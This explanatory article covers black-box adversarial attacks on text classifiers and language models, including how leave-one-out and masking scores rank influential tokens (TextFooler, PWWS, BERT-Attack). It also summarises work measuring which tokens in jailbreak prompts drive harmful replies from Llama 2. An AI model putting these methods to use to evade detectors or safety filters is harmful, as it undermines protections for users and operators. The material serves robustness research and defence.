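# Black-box attacks on language models that use causal effects to find influential tokens

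## What does it mean to attack a language model without its gradients?

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns more text, a label, or probabilities for a set of possible answers. Swapping one word in a film review can change a sentiment classifier's label from positive to negative, even though any human reader would still call the review positive. To exploit this, an attacker has to know which words the label depends on. One family of methods finds them without access to the model's internals. The attacker deletes, masks or replaces parts of the input, sends each altered version to the model, and measures how much the output changes. In statistics, that change is called a causal effect. Most papers on these attacks call it the "importance" or "saliency" of a word.

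Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, single characters or punctuation marks. *LLMbench* (2026), a paper on a tool for comparing models' outputs, points out that model families split text differently, so a token in one model is not the same unit as a token in another. Even the letter "x" can be one token or two, depending on the tokenizer. Most of the attacks alter whole words, and a few alter characters. Descriptions of these attacks usually use "token" to mean whichever unit the attacker alters.

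### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake, although a person would still read it the same way. Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software framework for attacks on text, includes an example with a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

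Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the much-copied TextFooler attack, put the requirement in two conditions. If F is the model, X the original text and X′ the altered one, then

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is some measure of similarity and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept.

The fastest way to find such an X′ is to use the gradient. A number called the loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if each number in the calculation changed a little. During training, developers use the gradient to adjust the model's weights. An attacker can compute the same kind of gradient for the input and use it to look for the edit that raises the loss most.

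Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to do this for text. They represent each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the row identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b at position i moves the 1 from one place to another, and the estimated change in the loss J is a simple difference of two derivatives:

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x(i,b) − ∂J/∂x(i,a).

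The attacker runs the model once (the forward pass) and computes the derivatives once (the backward pass) to get these values for every position and every possible replacement, then picks the replacement with the largest value. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" in a news item about Soweto moved a classifier from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

Without the gradient, an attacker has to try edits to get the same information. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, finding the best single-character substitution this way takes nearly 14,000 queries, where a query is one input sent to the target model. This is slower, but if the model returns its scores, the attacker can measure what each edit actually does. The gradient gives only a straight-line estimate of that effect, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping one token for another.

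*WADBERT* (2026) describes a detector of malicious web requests and reports tests of it against four black-box attacks and one attack that ranks words by gradient. The gradient attack had the highest success rate on both datasets. The attacks also choose replacement words differently, so ranking by gradient may not explain the whole gap.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two general ways to attack a classifier without its gradients. The attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for an input and for slightly modified copies of it, or can make random changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct answer. Both methods suit images well, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Words can't be adjusted this gradually, so attackers test text more coarsely, by removing a word, masking it or replacing it with another.

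### Levels of access

What an attacker can learn from such an experiment depends on what the model returns.

| Access | Other names | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full | White-box | Weights, architecture, gradients, internal activations |
| Scores | Score-based, soft-label, sometimes grey-box | Probabilities or confidence scores |
| Labels only | Hard-label, decision-based | The model's chosen label |
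| Sampled text only | Text-only | Generated text, which may differ from one query to the next |

Full access is realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for developers who test their own systems. Everything else in the table is black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST uses the terms "score-based" and "decision-based" for attacks that papers on text, such as *SEP-Attack* (2026) and *PivotAttack* (2026), call "soft-label" and "hard-label".

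"Grey-box" is used inconsistently. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) mentions that some authors use it for attacks in which the attacker sees the model's probabilities. NIST uses it for an attacker with partial inside knowledge, who might know the architecture but not the weights. An attacker who sees probabilities but knows nothing about the model's internals is therefore grey-box in the first usage and black-box in NIST's.

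A classifier's scores are the probabilities of the possible labels. A model that writes text calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, then draws the next token from that distribution. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs, along with the text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes this access by the number of top tokens the provider reveals, m, which ranges from 0 (text only) to the size of the vocabulary (the full distribution). In common deployments, m is at most 20.

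Even these scores can vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt over two weeks, and the log probabilities fluctuated around an average. They attribute such noise to other users' requests in the same processing batch and to differences in hardware and software between servers. A small change in score after an edit may therefore come from this noise rather than the edit.

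Access to scores has narrowed among the main closed models, which *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 log probabilities per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew log probabilities from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove log-probability settings from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. The same rule covers temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, so an attacker cannot simply turn the randomness down.

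Many other targets still return scores. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities on request. Many of these endpoints served open-weight models. But much of the research on attacks relies on scores, and its results may not hold for a chatbot that returns only text. An attacker can approximate the missing probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this option for researchers who study closed models, and notes that it is less efficient than reading a probability from a single pass.

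An attacker can also avoid most queries to the target by working on a surrogate model that they can inspect or query freely. The attacker builds adversarial examples on the surrogate, using gradients if available, and then tries them on the target. NIST reports that these examples often transfer, in part because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries.

### Finding the positions, then changing them

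Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has 50 possible substitutes. Each word can also be left alone, so there are 51²⁰ versions of the sentence, more than 10³⁴. No attacker can query the model with all of them, so most attacks reduce the search by splitting it into two stages.

In the selection stage, the attacker looks for the positions that most affect the model's prediction. The usual method removes or masks one word at a time and records the drop in the probability of the original label, though the exact scoring formula differs between attacks. This takes about n queries for a text of n words, before the attacker has tried any replacements. Jin and colleagues remark that this stage is "trivial" for anyone who can inspect the gradients, so a black-box attacker needs these queries because it has no gradients. In the modification stage, the attacker tries replacements at the highest-ranked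 position, such as synonyms or misspellings. If none of them changes the model's answer, the attacker typically keeps the one that most lowers the original label's probability and moves on to the next position.

*destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, calls this the "importance-ranking-then-substitution" paradigm. Eight of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their framework follow it, ranking words by importance and working greedily down the list. Others use genetic algorithms or similar methods that evolve whole sentences.

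Ranking the words first keeps the number of edits small, which helps the altered text stay close to the original. But the ranking usually comes from removing words, while the attack replaces them, and a word whose removal has a large effect may have no plausible synonym that helps the attack.

### How researchers score an attack

Accuracy after attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly once the attacker has finished. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the output changes as the attacker wants. Researchers normally leave out inputs that the model got wrong from the start, which gives the formula that Ghosh and Rusert use:

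attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, which works out to a success rate of about 85%. The reviews averaged 215 words, and the attack changed 6.1% of the words and made 1,134 queries per review. The original and altered reviews had a semantic similarity of 0.86. Jin and colleagues measured this by running both texts through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

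The number of queries matters because queries cost money and may attract attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so a thousand queries of 300 tokens each cost about $3 before the charge for output. That is a small amount for one text, but the total becomes expensive in a large experiment.

None of these measures is fully standardized. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives the wrong answer with at least a chosen level of confidence, so the success rate depends on that level. Query counts depend on whether failed attacks are included in the average. When Ghosh and Rusert attacked a classifier of Yelp reviews by removing one word at a time, they averaged 217 queries per text across all attacks but 156 across the successful ones.

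Similarity is the hardest criterion to pin down. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a text very different from the original. Comparing each version with the original instead, and retraining the model on augmented data, brought the success rate far below the published figures. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the similarity rule behind it. Jin and colleagues also asked human judges whether the altered sentences kept their meaning, which is closer to what the definition of an adversarial example requires.

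### Interventions and effects

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain causal terms using the example of an online forum. Users can show a male or a female icon, and posts with the female icon get fewer likes. The icon may be the cause, or the two groups may write about different topics. Topic would then be a confounder, which is something that influences both the icon and the likes. The forum could settle the question with an intervention, choosing each post's icon by coin flip and changing nothing else.

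Y(1) is the number of likes a post would get with the female icon, and Y(0) is the number it would get with the male one. These are the post's potential outcomes, and the effect on that post is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because each post appears with only one icon. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually estimate the average effect over many posts, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], instead.

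The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-notation distinguishes setting a value from observing it. E[y | x = 1] is the average of y among cases where x was observed to be 1, while E[y | do(x = 1)] is the average when someone sets x to 1. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal methods in language-model security, define the average causal effect as E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]. For text, they write do(replace token xᵢ) to mean replacing the token at position i with a neutral one.

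An attacker is better placed than the forum. The same text can go to the model twice, once intact and once with the token replaced, so both potential outcomes are there to see. The effect of token i on one input x is then

f(x) − f(x with token i replaced),

where f is the score the attacker is watching. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 with "perfect" in place and 0.60 with a mask there, the effect of that word in that review is 0.39. If the scores fluctuate, or the model returns only sampled text, the attacker has to repeat both queries and compare averages.

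The effect on one input can differ greatly from the average over many. Across thousands of reviews, the average effect of "perfect" might be small because some reviewers use it in phrases like "a perfect mess". An attacker altering a single review needs the effect on that review, while average effects are useful for finding words that sway a model across many inputs. Papers do not always use the terms this way. For example, Zhao and colleagues keep the name "average causal effect" for a token score that they compute on a single prompt.

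A "causal language model" predicts each token from the ones before it, as GPT models do. This use of "causal" is unrelated to causal effects. BERT uses context from both sides of a word, so it is not a causal language model, but an attacker can measure a word's causal effect on BERT's output in the same way.

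## How is the effect of a single token measured?

In the selection stage, an attacker who can see the model's output probabilities queries it with the original text, then with one word removed at a time. A word's removal effect is the drop in the true label's probability when that word is removed, and the words with the largest effects rank highest.

Researchers call this procedure leave-one-out. In statistics, the term usually means refitting a model with one data point missing, but here only the input changes and the model stays the same. The attacker can also leave out longer spans. In *TextBugger* (2018), the attacker first looks for the important sentences in a document, then deletes their words one at a time to find the important ones.

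### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.88 probability of being positive. The attacker deletes each of the nine words in turn.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| but | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| acting | 0.79 | 0.09 |
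| plot | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| is (second) | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| The (first) | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| the (second) | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| is (first) | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| thin | 0.96 | −0.08 |

"Superb" ranks highest. "Thin" has a negative effect, because the classifier becomes more confident in the positive label without it. It ranks last here, but it would rank fourth if the attacker sorted by absolute value.

The attacker now tries three synonyms for "superb". The probability of the positive label is 0.90 with "excellent", 0.83 with "magnificent" and 0.46 with "terrific". Because 0.46 is below one half, the classifier labels the review with "terrific" negative, although a person would still read it as positive. The attack took 13 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and three for the synonyms.

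The removal effect of "superb" is 0.47, while the substitution effects of its synonyms range from −0.02 to 0.42.

### What to put in the word's place

Deleting a word moves all the later words one place to the left. An attacker can instead keep the position and fill it with a placeholder. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, use the same placeholder for every word: the "unknown" token that word-based models substitute for any word outside their vocabulary. They call the result the Replace-1 score:

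R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ).

Here F is the model's score, and xᵢ is the token at position i. The "unknown" token suits DeepWordBug particularly well because the attack misspells words, and a word-based model usually turns a misspelled word into the same "unknown" token. A token's score from the selection stage is then also the effect of the first misspelling. If an attack uses synonyms instead, that score may differ from the effect of the first substitution.

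Gao and colleagues also proposed scores for recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads text in order. These scores compare shortened versions of the text:

- Temporal Head Score: THS(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)
- Temporal Tail Score: TTS(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)
- Combined Score: CS(xᵢ) = THS(xᵢ) + λ · TTS(xᵢ), where λ is a weight that the attacker chooses.

The head score of "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my". The tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". Neither score measures the effect of removing "favorite" from the full sentence. The head score of "thin" in the invented review above would compare "The plot is thin" with "The plot is", which leaves out the later praise for the acting.

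Head scores add up to F(full text) − F(empty text), because every shortened text between the empty one and the full one appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to this difference. For example, if two words support the same label and either is enough, removing one may change almost nothing, so both can score close to zero.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use BERT's mask token as the placeholder. BERT's original training task was to guess the words behind such masks. Their score is

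I(wᵢ) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with wᵢ masked),

where S is the sentence and o_y is the logit of the correct label y. Logits are the raw numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities, and they can reveal differences that probabilities hide. Suppose a two-label classifier is 99.9% sure of its answer and masking a word lowers this to 99%. The probability falls by only 0.009, but the gap between the two logits shrinks from 6.9 to 4.6. On the other hand, Li and colleagues look at one logit only. If masking a word lowers all the logits equally, the probabilities stay the same and the word still gets a positive score.

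Whether an attack deletes a word or marks it as unknown seems to matter little for its success. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared the two methods while holding the rest of the attack constant. They attacked BERT classifiers of Yelp reviews and of short film reviews, with three sets of permitted substitutes for each. The two methods' success rates differed by at most 1.6 percentage points in these six comparisons.

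TextFooler's formula deletes the word, but its released code replaces it with a marker for out-of-vocabulary words. A GitHub user noticed this and worried that BERT's tokenizer would split the marker into four tokens, which might affect how the model processed the other words. Someone replied that the marker was in the vocabulary, and that they had tested both methods and the difference was "not obvious". However, similar success rates do not show that the methods give each word the same score. A text with a gap or a placeholder may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

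### TextFooler's extra term

TextFooler's score depends on whether deleting the word changes the predicted label. If the label stays at Y, Jin and colleagues use the ordinary removal effect:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

Here F_Y is the model's score for label Y, and X∖wᵢ is the text without word wᵢ. If the deletion changes the label from Y to Ȳ, they add the rise in the new label's score:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖wᵢ) − F_Ȳ(X)].

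With two labels, any probability that one loses goes to the other, so the extra term doubles the score. In the example, the score for "superb" would rise from 0.47 to 0.94. The doubling never changes the ranking of the words, because a deletion that flips the label pushes the original label's probability below one half, which is already a larger fall than any deletion that leaves the label in place can cause.

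With three or more labels, the extra term can change the ranking. Suppose a news classifier gives "Business" a probability of 0.80 and two other topics 0.10 each. Deleting word A lowers "Business" to 0.40 and raises "World" to 0.45, which changes the label. Deleting word B lowers "Business" to 0.38 and raises the other two topics to 0.31 each, so the label stays the same. B ranks higher if the score counts only the fall in "Business", which is 0.42 for B and 0.40 for A. The extra term adds the 0.35 rise in "World" to A's score, so A ranks higher with 0.75.

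*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents its ranking rule as TextFooler's but reverses a sign in this formula, printing the second bracket as F_Ȳ(X) − F_Ȳ(X∖wᵢ). With two labels, the brackets then cancel, so every word whose deletion flips the label scores exactly zero, and "superb" would rank below "plot". The reversal is probably a misprint, because the AAAI 2020 version of the TextFooler paper (Jin and colleagues) uses the rise in the new label's score, as the method's logic requires.

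TextAttack, the framework by Morris and colleagues, computes this ranking without the extra term. By default, it also replaces the word with an unknown-word token rather than deleting it. Two attacks called "TextFooler" may therefore rank the words of the same text differently.

### TextFooler's substitution step and its results

After ranking the words, TextFooler drops stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It then goes through the remaining words in order of importance.

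For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 candidate replacements from a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) designed to place synonyms close together. A candidate's vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's. TextFooler keeps the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, puts each into the sentence, and discards those that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a sentence encoder.

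The target model then classifies the remaining versions. If any changes the label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the true label's score the most, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT and older kinds of neural network, with 1,000 test examples from each dataset. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 97.0% to 6.6% after the attack changed 13.9% of the words. On short news items it fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but the attack had to change 22% of the words. The attack also worked on textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a dataset of such sentence pairs, fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The weakest result against BERT was on fake-news detection, where its accuracy was still 19.3% after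 the attack. TextFooler could easily make the classifier call a real article fake, but making it call a fake article real was much harder.

Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributed by choosing words at random instead, while altering the same share of each text.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy before attack | After attack on ranked words | After attack on random words |
|---|---|---|---|
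| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News items | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

So with a fixed number of edits, it matters a great deal which words the attacker changes.

The quality of the altered texts was less clear. Human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of 100 film review sentences and 85% of 100 SNLI sentences. Grammar ratings fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 for the film reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI. But Jin and colleagues also reported some poor replacements, such as changing "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". They also warned that replacing "kid" with "girl" could change the correct answer in an entailment task, because a kid is not necessarily a girl.

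In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) retested TextFooler on BERT with stricter rules for replacements, including protection for names and pronouns and a higher sentence similarity threshold. TextFooler's success rate fell from 89.8% to 31.4% on short film reviews and from 98.7% to 76.0% on the longer IMDB reviews, so much of its original success depended on lenient rules. Their own attack gets synonyms from a large language model but still ranks words by leave-one-out, with an unknown-word token as the placeholder.

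### Including the effect of the replacement

Since removal effects do not show which words have useful synonyms, an attacker can try the synonyms before deciding on the order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, do this in an attack known as PWWS. For each word wᵢ, they measure the saliency, which is the removal effect with "unknown" as the placeholder:

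S(x, wᵢ) = P(y_true | x) − P(y_true | x with wᵢ unknown).

They also try every synonym of wᵢ in WordNet, a large lexical database, and find the one that lowers the true label's probability the most. For names of people, places and organizations, they add a name of the same type as a candidate. If wᵢ* is the best substitute, its substitution effect is

ΔPᵢ* = P(y_true | x) − P(y_true | x with wᵢ* in place of wᵢ).

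The final score multiplies the two measurements, after a softmax function has turned the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1:

H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ*, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

The softmax limits how much the saliencies affect the order. If the removal effects in the invented review were saliencies, "superb", with an effect of 0.47, would get a weight of 0.16, and "thin", with an effect of −0.08, would get 0.09. The ratio of these weights is only about 1.7. Substitution effects can differ by a much larger factor, so they largely determine the order.

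Ren and colleagues tested how much this helps, using the same synonyms in every version of the attack. A convolutional network, an older type of classifier, had 86.55% accuracy on IMDB reviews before the attack. Its accuracy fell to 10.00% when the attack went through the words in reading order, 9.64% when it ranked them by saliency alone, and 5.50% with PWWS. The attack replaced 15.06% of the words when it used reading order, 14.38% when it used saliency alone, and 3.81% with PWWS. On a recurrent network, saliency order did slightly worse than reading order on both measures.

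Yoo and colleagues made a similar comparison on BERT. This table shows their attack success rates, in percent, for three sources of substitutes: GloVe word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, and the lexical databases HowNet and WordNet.

| Ranking rule | Yelp, GloVe | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | Film reviews, GloVe | Film reviews, HowNet | Film reviews, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
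| Deletion | 33.7 | 91.9 | 54.3 | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Unknown token | 33.2 | 92.3 | 55.3 | 17.8 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| PWWS | 35.3 | 95.1 | 58.2 | 21.0 | 73.6 | 58.2 |
| Gradient | 33.2 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 19.8 | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| Random order | 29.9 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 17.6 | 48.8 | 53.4 |

PWWS had the highest success rate in every column, but it needs more queries because the attacker tries the synonyms of every word before making any change. Random order came within four points of deletion in four of the six columns. TextFooler's results seem to conflict with this because Jin and colleagues limited the random attack to the same share of altered words, whereas Yoo and colleagues let it continue through the whole text, so it would eventually reach the influential words. The ranking matters more when the attacker can change only a few words, although in Ren and colleagues' tests saliency alone reduced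 the number of changes only slightly.

### Comparing a judge's verdicts

Zhao and colleagues' survey, which defines the average causal effect with Pearl's do-notation, applies the same idea to models that write text. A chatbot's reply has no single "true label" whose probability could fall. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a judge, a separate model that reads the reply and decides whether it is harmful. They replace a token in the prompt with a neutral one, such as a hyphen or a padding token, and compare the verdicts:

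ACE(xᵢ) = |judge(x) − judge(x | do(xᵢ = neutral token))|.

The judge returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, so the effect is also either 0 or 1. This measure requires only the text of the reply, but it loses information about the size of the effect. For example, a token that makes a reply much milder without changing the verdict gets an effect of 0. Taking the absolute value also removes information about whether the verdict changed to harmful or to harmless.

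For a token that occurs in many prompts, Zhao and colleagues average this number:

ACE(token) = (1/N) · Σⱼ |judge(x⁽ʲ⁾) − judge(x⁽ʲ⁾ | do(token = padding))|,

where N is the number of prompts that contain the token. They include only prompts that had already drawn a harmful reply from the model. The average is therefore the share of those prompts for which neutralizing the token makes the reply harmless.

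Zhao and colleagues tested prompts on Llama 2, an open-weight model. Some tokens in prompts from a gradient-based attack had averages close to 0.7, while the highest average in fluent prompts written with another language model's help was 0.15. They conclude that the effect of the fluent prompts came from their overall meaning rather than from a few tokens. A prompt can therefore have a large effect even if each of its tokens scores low.

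For this measure, Zhao and colleagues cite Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*, who built a detector of lies, harmful replies and other misbehavior. But the two measurements differ. Zhang and colleagues also replace each token with a hyphen, then record the change in attention scores, numbers inside the model that govern how much each token draws on the others:

CE(xᵢ) = ‖AS − AS′(xᵢ)‖,

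where AS and AS′(xᵢ) are the scores before and after the replacement, and the bars denote the Euclidean distance between them. They chose attention because it responded more strongly than the output did, with typical distances of 2 to 3 against changes in logits below 0.2. An outside attacker cannot make this measurement, because it requires access to the model's internals. It is also an effect on the model's processing, and a large one need not change the reply.

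### Measuring groups of words

Leave-one-out can miss words that matter together. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "A interesting and important film". Both adjectives make the review positive, so replacing only "interesting" with "boring" produces a contradictory sentence. The method replaces both, producing "A boring and unimportant film". If a word has no antonym, it uses a mask instead.

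They define the causal effect of a word group g as the shift in the model's whole output distribution, from p before the change to p′ after it:

effect(g) = ½ KLD(p′ ‖ p) + ½ KLD(p ‖ p′).

KLD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KLD(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log[p(y) / q(y)].

The sum runs over all labels y. Song and colleagues call their measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their printed formula compares the two distributions directly instead of comparing each with their average, as that divergence does.

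Looking at the whole distribution can reveal effects that do not change the true label's score. Suppose that masking two words in a news item leaves the true label, "Business", at 0.60 but moves 0.30 of the probability from "Sci/Tech" to "World". The removal effect on "Business" is zero, while the divergence is positive. But the divergence is never negative, so an attacker cannot tell from it whether the true label became more or less likely.

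A text of 20 words contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so Song and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only the best few options at each step. They start with the two words that have the largest individual effects, pair each with every other candidate word, keep the two best pairs, and extend those to groups of three.

The published method is meant to train classifiers that rely less on misleading words. It is not fully black-box, because it uses gradients to choose the candidate words. An attacker could choose the candidates by leave-one-out instead, but words with redundant effects can each score close to zero, so this might discard the words that the group search is meant to find.

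## Are these scores causal effects, and of what?

A removal effect is the difference between two outputs of one model. Statisticians call a difference a causal effect only under certain conditions, and Feder and colleagues list three in their survey. Ignorability requires that nothing influences both which treatment a case receives and how the case would turn out. On the online forum, this fails if experienced users are the ones who change their icons and they also write more popular posts. Positivity requires that every case could have received either treatment. Consistency requires that the treatment is the same in every case. If some female icons were red and others blue, and the color affected the likes, "the effect of the female icon" would have no single value.

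An attacker meets the conditions of ignorability and positivity automatically. The attacker submits the same review with and without "excellent", so nothing else differs. If the model always returns the same score for the same text, the difference between the two scores is the exact effect on that text. Someone who only reads reviews, by contrast, might find that those containing "excellent" are more positive because their writers also tend to write "loved it". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) criticize these scores in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they accept that for a single trained model "there is no ambiguity" about why confidence drops when someone replaces part of the input, since the replacement caused the drop.

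Consistency is harder to satisfy, because there are several ways to remove a word. The attacker can delete it, mask it, or replace it with an unknown-word or padding token. Each comparison gives the exact effect of only that particular change.

### The choice of replacement

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) show in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* how much the choice of replacement can matter. They take the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment classifier gives a 0.979 probability of being positive, and replace the second comma in three ways.

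| In place of the comma | Probability of "positive" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 0.890 | 0.089 |
| "a" | 0.977 | 0.002 |
| "not" | 0.457 | 0.522 |

All three effects are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much the comma matters. Kim and colleagues distrust the padding token because neural networks tend to be less confident about inputs that differ from their training data. Padding can therefore lower the score even if the token it replaced contributed nothing.

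Their remedy is to average over plausible replacements. BERT estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to appear in the gap, and the target model scores the text with each candidate filled in:

p(y | x without xᵢ) = Σ p(y | x with x̃ in place of xᵢ) · p(x̃ | rest of the text).

The sum runs over all candidates x̃ with a likelihood above 0.00001. In the example, BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so "not" barely affects the average. Kim and colleagues then compare this average with the original probability on a log-odds scale. In 500 film review sentences, words that annotators had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the word. In a second test, they replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, and the classifier's confidence fell faster when averaging had chosen the words.

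Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, object that this second test favors averaging, because the test and the method both use BERT to fill the gaps. When they repeated the test but deleted the words instead, averaging came last of four methods and plain deletion came first. They also tried measures without this bias. In one, they deleted the top 10% of words from every training and test sentence and retrained the classifier, whose accuracy should fall furthest when the deleted words matter most. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with words chosen by deletion, 76.2% with words chosen by averaging and 89.2% with random words. When they deleted 20% or 30% of the words, the difference between deletion and averaging was not statistically significant. Overall, they found no evidence that averaging is better than deletion.

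Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the averaging. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so nearly all the weight in the average goes to the original word. The score of "hot" is therefore close to zero however the classifier uses it, and it stayed there when they randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. This affects many words, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

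An example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) helps explain the flaw. A function returns the first of its two inputs, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the inputs are always equal, with both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Suppose both are 1, and someone replaces x₁ with values that are plausible given x₂. The only plausible value is 1, so the effect is zero, although x₁ alone determines the output. If the replacement ignores x₂, it is 0 half the time, so the average effect is 0.5. Janzing and colleagues argue for replacements that ignore the other inputs, because an intervention on one input breaks its connection with the rest.

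For text, this advice leads back to the original problem. Replacement words drawn without regard to context usually make nonsense, while those that fit the context may carry the same information as the original word, and no replacement entirely avoids both difficulties.

### How much do unnatural inputs matter?

A classifier's response to nonsense may have little to do with what it learned. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output for that token depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and so does every removal effect calculated from that output.

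In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that models can stay confident when very little of the input is left. They repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph of text, with a confidence of 0.78. When they had reduced the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged about two words. People scored 32 on the shortened reading-comprehension questions, compared with 81 on the full ones.

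In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph described where both teams had practiced. The first word removed was "Broncos". No person could answer the question without it, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues say this is a failure of the model, not the measurement. Leave-one-out would correctly show that "Broncos" had little effect on the answer, so a score that seems absurd to a person can still be an accurate causal effect.

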